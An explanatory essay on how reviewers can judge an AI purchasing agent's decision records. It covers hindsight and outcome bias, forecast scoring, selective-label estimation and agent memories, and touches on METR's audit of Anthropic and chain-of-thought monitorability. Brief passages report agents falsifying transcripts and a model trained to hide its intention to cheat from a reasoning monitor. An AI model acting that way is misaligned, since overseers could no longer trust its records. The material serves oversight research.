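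Outsiders can't fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR.

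Newer terms give METR more freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has waived its right to block METR's assessments and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

A reviewer who examines only a record's arguments can also miss a danger that the record never mentions. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that for eleven months Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons weren't working on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The company's February 2026 risk report hadn't considered those platforms as a source of risk, so a red-teamer could have refuted every argument in it without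 finding the fault.

Anthropic has tried using one of its own models as a critic with access to internal documents. According to iXBT, Claude Mythos 5 described the August report as mostly candid, but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported and that the report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A reviewer with only the published report could not have objected to the omitted incident, though this kind of internal critique does not replace an outside review.

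### Measuring a reviewer with planted flaws

A reviewer's objections cover only the problems they found. One way to estimate how many they missed is to plant known flaws in some test records, mix those records with sound ones and count how many of the flaws the reviewer finds. Dai and colleagues did something similar, but the task was to spot altered records rather than bad reasoning in genuine ones.

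In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, by sending them three papers with nine major errors inserted in each. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors, or 29%. Short training courses made little difference. These were experienced people checking work in their own field, so a firm shouldn't assume that its red-teamers, human or AI, do much better until it has tested them.

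To test a reviewer, a purchasing firm could take 100 past orders that experienced buyers consider sound and plant one flaw in each of 40 of them, such as a rejected offer with the delivery date left out, a cost calculation with the wrong sign, or a reason that the listed information doesn't support. Suppose the reviewer correctly identifies 28 of the 40 flaws and raises a serious but mistaken objection to 15 of the 60 sound orders. The detection rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 25%. With only 40 flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%.

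A reviewer should get credit only for identifying the actual flaw. Otherwise, someone who objects to every order would score 100% on detection, and someone who objects to a flawed order for the wrong reason would get credit without having found the flaw. The firm should also mix the test records into the normal workload, because people read more carefully when they know they're being tested.

The firm can also use these records to test whether rationales mislead reviewers. It gives half its reviewers the flawed orders with the agent's rationale and the other half the same orders without it. If the first group finds 50% of the flaws and the second finds 70%, the rationale is making flaws harder to find. For this test, the planted flaws must be detectable without the rationale.

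The result depends heavily on how hard the flaws are to find. Anthropic supported part of its 2025 argument with trials in which human and AI auditors found a problem that researchers had trained into a model. METR wasn't surprised, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, and it thought the trials provided little evidence about subtle or rare problems. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of agent misbehaviour, but decided against it because the examples didn't match what the monitors were meant to detect.

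Flaws from real reviews make better tests than invented ones. A missing survey answer counted as a "no" and a unanimous result that leaves out the first round of answers are both small, realistic and easy to overlook. A firm can collect such cases and report detection rates separately for easy and hard ones. The collection will still contain only mistakes that somebody has already noticed, so a reviewer who finds all of them may be no better at finding a new kind.

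## Judging past decisions by what was known at the time

A reviewer usually knows how a real order turned out. The agent didn't, and the outcome doesn't change what it knew when it ordered. Yet if B delivers three weeks late, the order looks foolish, and if B delivers on time, few people will ask whether punctuality was worth an extra 500 euros.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

A good decision makes sense given the information and the stakes at the time, whatever happens later. Suppose a late part would cost the firm 10,000 euros, and the agent has good evidence that supplier B delivers 90% of orders on time and supplier A only 70%. Choosing B costs 500 euros more but reduces the expected loss by 2,000 euros, so it's the right choice even though B will be late on about one order in ten. An agent that picks B because it comes first in the list has decided badly, even if the part arrives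 early.

Outcomes can still be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988) point out in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that a reviewer often doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. After a space-shuttle accident, for example, it is reasonable to suspect at first that somebody decided badly. Baron and Hershey think judging by results makes most sense when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators.

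A firm that has only a list of orders and delivery dates is in this position. A decision record written before the delivery helps because it shows the reviewer what the agent knew and predicted. If that record is complete and honest, the delivery is no further evidence of whether the order was a good decision, though it helps the firm estimate how punctual B will be next time. A record written after the delivery lacks this advantage because the agent can fit its reasons to the result.

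Under this standard, a reviewer can still fault an agent that never looked for the relevant facts, by asking what a quick check would have found. But the reviewer should name only checks they would have wanted before every order of this kind, because once B is late, it's easy to think of the one phone call that would have revealed the problem.

### Hindsight bias

People who know an outcome have trouble reconstructing how uncertain it was beforehand. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the real one, so most of them read a false ending.

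Students who read that the British had won put the probability of a British victory at 57% on average, compared with 34% among those who read no ending. Across six versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reporting an outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

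An outcome can be evidence of how likely it was, so some of this increase may have been reasonable. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, students guessed the estimates of other students who had read no ending. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't.

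Fischhoff's paper also describes the study that most closely resembles the use of a decision record. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't. The researchers could detect this only because they had kept the original forecasts. Fischhoff argues that such errors also prevent learning, since people who think they saw an event coming have little reason to change how they predict.

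Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in its database of replication studies, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One failure, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. The other, by Pinto (2024), reports its result in almost the same words, so the two failures may not be independent.

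Hindsight bias may partly be a side effect of learning. In an experiment reported in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, people who learned new facts misremembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth, but also made better estimates about new cases. Learning that B was late may therefore help a buyer judge the next order while making it harder to judge the last one.

### Outcome bias

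Even a reviewer who knows the exact probabilities may judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. Students gave the decision 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, the average difference was 0.70. Seven of the eight students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, but they showed the bias too.

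The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than they did, so Baron and Hershey ran an experiment with gambles to rule this out. A man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. Participants knew that a fair roulette wheel would settle the gamble and that he had no other information. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

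*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was larger than in the original study, where each student rated both versions and many remembered their earlier answer. No group read the case without an outcome, so the replication can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

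Most participants in the replication thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 said outcomes definitely or probably shouldn't count, and even they rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 compared with 0.96. Telling a firm's reviewers to ignore the delivery date may therefore have little effect on its own. Hiding the date until they have written down their judgement takes little effort and doesn't depend on their self-control.

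### What to fix before the outcome

A reviewer can compare a forecast with what happened only if the agent or the firm has settled four things in advance:

- the forecast, as a number such as 90%, because "likely" can fit almost any result
- the deadline, for example 5 p.m. on 14 March
- how somebody will judge the outcome, for example by whether the warehouse has scanned in the complete order
- a timestamp that an outsider can verify, such as a hash that an outside witness stored before the delivery

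The supplier record contains only the number, so "on time" could mean by the date in B's quote or by the date the firm needs the part. If B ships the part on time but it then spends a week in customs, the firm could count the forecast as right or wrong, whichever suits it. The rules for scoring forecasts should also cover cancelled orders, since a firm that drops awkward cases can improve its record without forecasting any better.

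Even with verified timestamps, the firm could store two versions of the record, one with a 90% forecast and one with 40%, and after the delivery produce whichever looks better. To prevent this, the witness needs a list with exactly one forecast for each order.

Researchers have a similar practice called preregistration. Before collecting data, Aiyer and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses and their rules for excluding participants, and they labelled unplanned analyses as exploratory. A firm could likewise allow people to add to a decision record after delivery, as long as each addition is dated and the original stays unchanged.

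### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a set of forecasts was from what happened. It is the average squared difference between each forecast's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and somebody who always forecasts 50% gets 0.25.

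Suppose the agent gives each of ten orders a 90% chance of arriving on time, and seven do. Its score is

(7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 3 × (0.9 − 0)²) / 10 = (0.07 + 2.43) / 10 = 0.25

The agent would have done just as well by forecasting 50% every time. Almost all of its penalty comes from the three late orders, because squaring makes confident mistakes expensive. A forecast of 70% for every order would have scored

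(7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 3 × (0.7 − 0)²) / 10 = (0.63 + 1.47) / 10 = 0.21

The score also rewards honesty. If an order has a probability p of arriving on time and the agent states f, the agent's expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term doesn't depend on f, and the second is zero only when f = p, so the expected score is lowest when the agent states the true probability.

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that always stating the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate which cases will succeed. The forecaster who says 70% for all ten orders does this. Another forecaster might give five orders a 100% chance and the other five 40%. If all of the first five and two of the others arrive on time, this forecaster is also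 calibrated and scores 0.12, and the firm knows which orders need a backup plan.

#### Why ten orders prove little

Seven on-time deliveries out of ten suggest that a 90% forecast was too confident, but they don't establish it. If the true chance were 90% for each order, seven or fewer would arrive on time in about 7% of sets of ten. The results are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

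One or two deliveries can also change which forecast looks better.

| On-time deliveries out of ten | Score for forecasting 90% | Score for forecasting 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

With 100 orders, the firm could be much more certain. If the true chance were 90%, the probability of 70 or fewer arriving on time would be less than one in a million. This assumes the deliveries are independent. If one port strike delayed 30 orders, those delays are closer to one piece of bad luck than to 30 separate failures.

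### How well AI agents forecast their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate whether a proposed solution to a programming task was correct. Each agent judged the work of another agent running on the same model. The averages cover 100 tasks.

| Model | Average forecast | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
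| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An agent that forecast a 73% chance of success every time and succeeded in 35% of cases would have a Brier score of 0.37, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%.

Agents that forecast a task's outcome before anyone had attempted it were slightly better at distinguishing future successes from failures than agents that forecast afterward, even though the early forecasters had less information. The differences were too small to be statistically reliable. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success because it depended on a setting that was hard to identify. Another agent saw the finished code, thought it looked sound, and gave it 82%, but the code failed. These results modestly support recording a forecast before the work begins as well as after it is done.

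Telling agents to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2 Codex a statistical correction worked far better. It cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual success to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. A purchasing firm with enough past forecasts could make such a correction itself, for instance by reading the agent's "90%" as 70%, but this wouldn't help it tell which orders will be late.

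These models are no longer the newest, but optimism seems to be common. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models separately for the chances that something would succeed and that it would fail, and found that 14 leaned towards optimism. A firm can run the same test on its agent before it has any delivery dates. If the agent gives B a 90% chance of being on time and, in a separate run, a 25% chance of being late, the two answers can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%.

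*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training agents on whether their past attempts succeeded made their confidence a more reliable early predictor of the result. Such training requires records of outcomes as well as forecasts.

### Do AI reviewers have the same biases?

An AI reviewer may not share human hindsight bias. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models everyday situations, revealed a result, and told them to set it aside and predict from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the revealed result a slightly lower probability than when they hadn't seen it, whereas people in Fischhoff's experiment gave it a higher one.

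Jhang doesn't identify the cause, and the models may have seen the publicly available test items in training. Without the instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher. Jhang also cites research that did find signs of hindsight bias when models compared clinical histories, so the safest course is to test the reviewer on the firm's own records, with and without the outcome included.

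There is better evidence that agents benefit from writing their assessment early. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had agents list their main claims, the checks behind them and their confidence before reading a user's complaint. On one set of code reviews, this reduced the rate at which five Gemini models abandoned correct work after a mistaken complaint from 9–28% to 0–0.23%. Writing the same record after reading the complaint produced very little of this improvement.

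A complaint isn't an outcome, and the agents also received a rule for using the record, so the record alone may not explain the whole improvement. The strongest model also did slightly worse with the method on a small set of report reviews. But the comparison between early and late records supports the same precaution that the Nixon study suggests for people.

### Does reviewing past decisions improve later ones?

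Structured reviews after a task seem to improve people's performance. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations over control groups. That puts the average debriefed participant ahead of about 75% of the control participants. Keiser and Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies and found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

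Much of this research concerns training, where people or teams practise a task, discuss it and soon try a similar one. A purchasing department may wait months for a delivery and never face quite the same choice again. The studies also can't show that a written record caused the improvement, since a debrief usually combines feedback, discussion and another attempt.

The findings apply even less directly to AI agents. After a fair review of an order, a person remembers the debrief, but a model with fixed weights will repeat the mistake on the next order unless someone changes its instructions, gives it a stored lesson or trains it further.

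What reviewers hold people accountable for also affects how those people think. Lerner and Tetlock's research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that expecting to justify a decision improves thinking only under particular conditions. People are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience that is well informed, has views they don't know, cares about accuracy, and is more interested in how they decided than in the result. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to look for arguments in favour of what they have already done.

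This is a reason for the purchasing department to ask buyers how they compared the suppliers instead of punishing the buyers for each late part. A buyer who expects to be punished for late parts may pay far too much for on-time delivery.

### Defensive writing

One objection is that people who expect a review will write for the reviewer. They may leave out doubts, list every conceivable risk to avoid being accused of missing one, or settle the real question off the record by phone. Judging the process could make this worse, because a well-written record is easier to produce than a good decision. AI agents can do something similar. In the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified their transcripts. An agent trained to produce records that reviewers like may also learn to sound careful.

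Scoring forecasts gives the log's writer a reason to fill in at least one field honestly. An agent that says 70% to be safe when it has good reason to believe 90% worsens its expected Brier score on that forecast by 0.04. The incentive works only if the score matters to the person or is part of the agent's training, and only if the agent can't choose which forecasts count. Otherwise, it could improve its score by making forecasts only for its most predictable orders.

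The score doesn't make the written reasons honest. A firm can reduce the incentive to polish them by letting people record doubts without penalty, and by crediting them with good judgement when a doubt proves justified. It can also compare the records with deliveries over a year. If every rationale looks careful but a third of the orders given a 90% chance of arriving on time are late, the firm has good reason to trust the rationales less, even if it can't fault any single one.

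## Learning from records which choices work better

The firm sees only the outcomes of the options the agent chose. A year of delivery dates can show that the agent's 90% forecasts for B were too high, but not whether A would have done better, because A never got those orders.

### The missing outcome in bail decisions

Much of the research on this problem concerns bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial. The court learns whether the defendant would come back for their hearing only if the judge releases them. In *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024), D is 1 if the judge grants bail, Y is 1 if the defendant returns, and the data contain Y only when D is 1.

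Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017 (in machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome), and Kleinberg and colleagues studied it again in 2018. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that past bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk-assessment software is supposed to predict, so the software can learn only from people judges released.

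Judges may also know things that are missing from the data, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose judges release young defendants only if a relative in the courtroom promises to bring them back, and nobody records the promise. Nearly all of those released return. Software trained on these records could rate young defendants as low-risk and recommend releasing the ones who have no such relative. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information makes both the predictions and their evaluations misleading. Similarly, A will look punctual if the purchasing agent gives it only the orders with generous deadlines.

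Researchers have found a partial solution to this problem. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), bail studies have relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random and that some judges are more lenient than others. In a made-up example, two judges each get 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 fail to return, and the lenient judge releases 90, of whom 15 fail to return. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, the extra 30 people account for 9 of the failures. Their failure rate is therefore about 30%, compared with 10% for the others. The court can now estimate the risk for people whom only the strict judge would detain, but not for the ten whom both judges would detain.

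Another approach is to assume that a case would have gone badly if several experienced people consistently rejected it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that expert knowledge can partly make up for the missing outcomes. This is reasonable when the experts have good independent grounds. But if every buyer at the firm avoids A because of the same rumour, the firm would be treating that rumour as data about late deliveries.

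Replaying the agent doesn't help either. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) explains when a replay can show how a different system would have performed. Replay works for image-recognition software because the correct answer for each image is on file and doesn't depend on what the software guessed. Replaying a purchase can show the firm which supplier another version of the agent would pick, but not when supplier A would have delivered.

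### A worked example with 100 orders

The firm can get better evidence if it makes some choices at random and records the choice probability, meaning the probability that the system would pick each option at the time. In an invented example, an agent names the supplier it prefers, which is A for ordinary orders and B for urgent ones. The harness then orders from the preferred supplier with probability 0.8 and from the other with probability 0.2.

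| Orders | Probability of choosing A | Sent to A | On time from A | Sent to B | On time from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 urgent | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 32 |
| 50 ordinary | 0.8 | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| All 100 | | 50 | 41 (82%) | 50 | 41 (82%) |

Both suppliers delivered 82% of their orders on time, so the firm seems to be wasting 500 euros whenever it chooses B. But A got mostly ordinary orders, which were easier to deliver on time. To correct for this, the firm can divide each outcome by the probability of the choice that produced it:

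estimated on-time rate if the firm always chose A = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ)

Here n is the total number of orders, and the sum covers only the orders that went to A. For each of them, yᵢ is 1 if the part arrived on time and 0 if it didn't, and pᵢ is the probability with which the harness chose A. For the 100 orders, this gives

(5/0.2 + 36/0.8) / 100 = (25 + 45) / 100 = 70%

Each urgent order that went to A counts five times, because it stands in for four others that went to B. Each ordinary one counts 1.25 times. The same calculation for B gives

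(32/0.8 + 9/0.2) / 100 = (40 + 45) / 100 = 85%

B is therefore an estimated 15 percentage points more punctual, and the whole difference comes from urgent orders. The firm can use the same data to evaluate a rule it never strictly followed, such as sending every urgent order to B and every ordinary one to A. The estimated on-time rate under that rule is (32/0.8 + 36/0.8) / 100 = 85%, the same as always choosing B, but each ordinary order costs 500 euros less.

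Real data can mislead in the same way. Bottou and colleagues describe a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall success rate because doctors used it more often on small stones, which were easier to treat.

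With only two kinds of order, the firm could get the same estimates by comparing the suppliers separately within each kind. Recorded probabilities are more useful when the agent's preference depends on many things, including some that aren't recorded. If an email from B's salesman made the agent prefer B, the harness still chose between the two suppliers at random afterwards, so the email can't distort the comparison.

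The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The recorded probability is the one that the harness really used.
- Every option the firm wants to evaluate had some chance of being chosen for every kind of order.
- The firm knows the outcome of every order it placed, including the ones it would rather forget.
- One order doesn't affect another, and future orders resemble past ones.

The last of these can easily fail. A may deliver well with half the firm's orders but badly with all of them. Bottou and colleagues call the first part an isolation assumption. They recommend stating it and measuring other quantities to detect when it no longer holds.

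### Rare choices and choices never made

The estimates for the two suppliers are much less certain than they look. For A's 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, twice the margin for the raw 82%. The 15-point gap between the suppliers could therefore easily be due to chance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the ten urgent orders, because each has so much weight.

The estimate becomes less reliable as the probability falls. Suppose the harness had chosen A for urgent orders with probability 0.02, and only one of the 50 had gone to A. That order would have a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. The estimate for A would be (50 + 45) / 100 = 95% if the order arrived on time and 45% if it was late, so one delivery could change the estimate by 50 percentage points.

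Bottou and colleagues deal with this by discarding outcomes whose weight exceeds a limit, then calculating how much the discarded cases could change the result. In this example, the firm would drop the urgent order. The ordinary orders contribute 45 points and the missing half of the orders could add 0 to 50, so A's rate is between 45% and 95%, even before allowing for chance among the ordinary orders. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting either single figure. To narrow it, the firm could send more urgent orders to A, because collecting more ordinary ones wouldn't help.

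If the probability is zero, no amount of data helps. If an agent always sends urgent orders to B, the firm learns nothing about how A would handle them, even after 100,000 orders. The 2018 paper on expert consistency gives an example from the courts, where some defendants may be ineligible for bail, so nobody observes what they would do if released.

Trying the less favoured option costs money. If A is 30 percentage points less likely to deliver urgent orders on time and a late part costs 10,000 euros, each urgent order sent to A saves the firm 500 euros on the price but costs it an expected 3,000 euros in delays. Ten such orders would have a net cost of about 25,000 euros. A firm might reasonably limit its experiments to cheap parts and to decisions where the options look about equally good. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random to improve its data, which is why the bail researchers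 relied on differences between judges.

The method can work very well when single decisions matter little. Bottou and colleagues tested it on Microsoft's Bing search engine, where advertisements need a minimum score to appear above the search results. For five weeks, they multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and collected data on 22 million pages of results. They then estimated what would have happened with other minimums. They checked one estimate by running a separate test with the minimum about 18% lower, and the results closely matched the prediction. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but had no statistically significant effect on clicks or revenue. The estimates were much less certain for minimums outside the range they had tried. A purchasing department with 400 orders a year can use the same formula but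 can expect much less precise estimates.

### Why stated confidence isn't a choice probability

The 90% in the supplier record is the forecast probability that B will deliver on time. The formula instead requires the probability that the agent would choose B. An agent could be certain to choose B while giving it only a 60% chance of delivering on time.

Asking the model how likely it was to choose B wouldn't solve this, because the number it generates in reply may not match how often it would make that choice. In the earlier replay example, the agent chose B in 92 of 100 unchanged runs, so its choice probability was about 0.92, regardless of any number it might have reported.

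The probabilities that a model calculates for each token can also be misleading. If the model writes a page of argument for supplier B before filling in the supplier's name, the probability of "B" at that point could be 0.999, even though it might have argued for A in another run. The choice probability has to account for all the reasoning the model might have written, not just the text it happened to produce.

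Repeated replay gives an estimate of a choice's probability, but a rough one if the choice is rare. If A came up in 8 of 100 runs, its true probability could plausibly be from 4% to 15%, so the weight on that order could be from about 7 to 24. Letting the harness make the draw, as in the 100-order example, is simpler and more accurate because the firm then sets the probability itself.

The record should then include the agent's preference, the probability and the result of the draw. If the harness overrules the agent, orders from A and later asks the model for its reason, the model may well give a good argument for A, as did the people who explained why they preferred a photograph they had rejected.

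### Agents that reuse their own records

Developers also let agents learn from records more directly, by putting text from earlier runs into the instructions for the next one. In *Reflexion* (2023), an early example, the agent gets a simple result after an attempt, such as pass or fail, writes a short summary of what went wrong, and reads it before trying again. Compared with strong existing methods, this improved results by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds on AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The gains were 20% on questions that require reasoning and up to 11% on programming problems.

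The model's weights stay the same throughout, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) emphasises, so a developer can read the lessons and delete a bad one. The idea has since become its own field. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys agents that improve through written feedback from themselves, people, tools or other models. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies feedback and memory as the two basic mechanisms of such improvement.

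*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory that carries lessons from one task to the next. When the agent finishes a task, a language model judges whether it succeeded. The system then extracts several lessons from the run, each with a title, a one-sentence description and content that can include the rationale for a decision. For each new task, the system looks up the most similar past experiences and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

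They tested this on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, and on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Benchmark | Success without memory | Success with ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 54.0% | 57.4% |

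These models are old by now, but the gains are consistent. Lessons from failures contributed to these gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.5% of WebArena's shopping tasks with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

The researchers improved the results further by having the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts before writing its lessons. This partly solves the missing-outcome problem, since the attempts show what happens when the agent makes different choices on the same task. The method works on a simulated website because the site can start afresh for each attempt, but a firm that needs one machine part can't order it five times under identical conditions.

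#### When the memory contains mistakes

On the shopping tasks, the judge in ReasoningBank matched the true result only 72.7% of the time, so the system mislabeled more than a quarter of the runs. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy and found that success rates were similar when the judge was 70% to 90% accurate and highest when it was 100% accurate.

That is encouraging, but the simulated judges made errors at random, whereas real errors may follow a pattern. Khalifa and colleagues showed that AI judges accept more failed tasks as successes when the agent's reasoning sounds better, and a memory built on such verdicts would keep accumulating well-argued mistakes. ReasoningBank also adds new lessons to the old ones without removing those that later experience contradicts.

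Memory can make an agent perform worse. A rival system that stores successful routines raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on the shopping tasks to 44.4%, but the rate fell to 42.2% when the researchers gave the system failed runs too. On the small set of multi-website tasks, the same system reduced the model's success rate from 10.3% to 3.4%, probably a difference of only two tasks. These results fit the idea that agents repeat errors they find in memory, but they don't prove it, because the researchers didn't trace particular mistakes from a stored run to a new one.

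#### When the stored reason was a rationalisation

Suppose the purchasing agent ordered from B because B came first in the list, but recorded "A often delivers late" as its reason. B delivered on time, so the system counts the order as a success and stores the lesson "Avoid A when punctuality matters", even though B's delivery is no evidence about A.

A month later, the quote tool lists A first, but the agent applies the lesson, chooses B, and gives A's lateness as its reason. If a reviewer replays this second order without the lesson, the agent chooses A, so the stated reason passes the test. The reason now drives the decision, though it began as an excuse and nobody checked whether it was true.

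The mistake is also hard to correct because the agent avoids A, so the firm gets no new deliveries from A that could contradict the lesson. Each punctual delivery from B looks like another success for the rule, and the agent may store the lesson again in slightly different words. An auditor could then find five entries about A's lateness and count them as five separate pieces of evidence.

ReasoningBank may be particularly exposed to this. Because web pages are long, it uses the agent's thinking in place of what the agent observed. If the agent misdescribed a page, a lesson based on that run could repeat the error, and the original page wouldn't be available to check it against.

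Checking whether the decision turned out well doesn't catch such cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a training method called V-STaR, which adds a second model to filter out bad reasoning that reached the right answer by accident. That should help when the reasoning contains visible errors, but a good rationalisation may not contain any.

A safer memory would store A's delivery figures, with a link to the delivery log, instead of a general verdict on A. It would mark lessons that came only from the agent's own explanation and give each an expiry date. The firm could also keep sending A an occasional order, at a known probability, to collect new delivery data that could disprove a false lesson.

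### When training spoils the evidence

Storing a lesson changes what the agent reads, while training changes the model itself and can make its records less reliable for reviewers. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to make better decisions, or it may learn only to write reasoning that looks better.

In the earlier example, a salesman's offer influenced 100 of 400 orders, and the agent mentioned the offer in 40 of those 100. Suppose the firm now trains the agent with an automatic grader that penalises any mention of such offers, and the number of mentions falls to five. The records alone don't show whether the offers have almost stopped working or the agent just mentions them less often. If the offers still influence 100 orders, the training has left the firm worse off. An order with no mention of an offer now has a 24% chance of having been influenced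 (95 of 395), up from 17% before the training and close to the 25% for all orders, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from the absence of a mention.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported this kind of effect in 2025. When they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it could learn to hide the intention and carry on cheating.

It is less clear how quickly ordinary training causes such damage. An OpenAI evaluation found that reinforcement learning (training with rewards) at the scale then in use didn't appear to make models' behaviour meaningfully harder to predict from their reasoning. Grading the reasoning itself could still be harmful. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave another reason for optimism, since a model that can't control its reasoning text will have difficulty hiding anything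 there.

By November the company was less optimistic. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase the second. They acknowledge that both measures are imperfect, but they expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. The finding about generated text matters for decision records because a firm that trains its agent on old records is training it on model-generated text.

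### Keeping learning and evidence apart

The most direct protection is to hide the reasoning from whatever assigns the reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, includes guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines state that automated graders shouldn't be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning and recommend keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite. These are recommendations that not every developer necessarily follows, and they don't cover how companies use a model after training.

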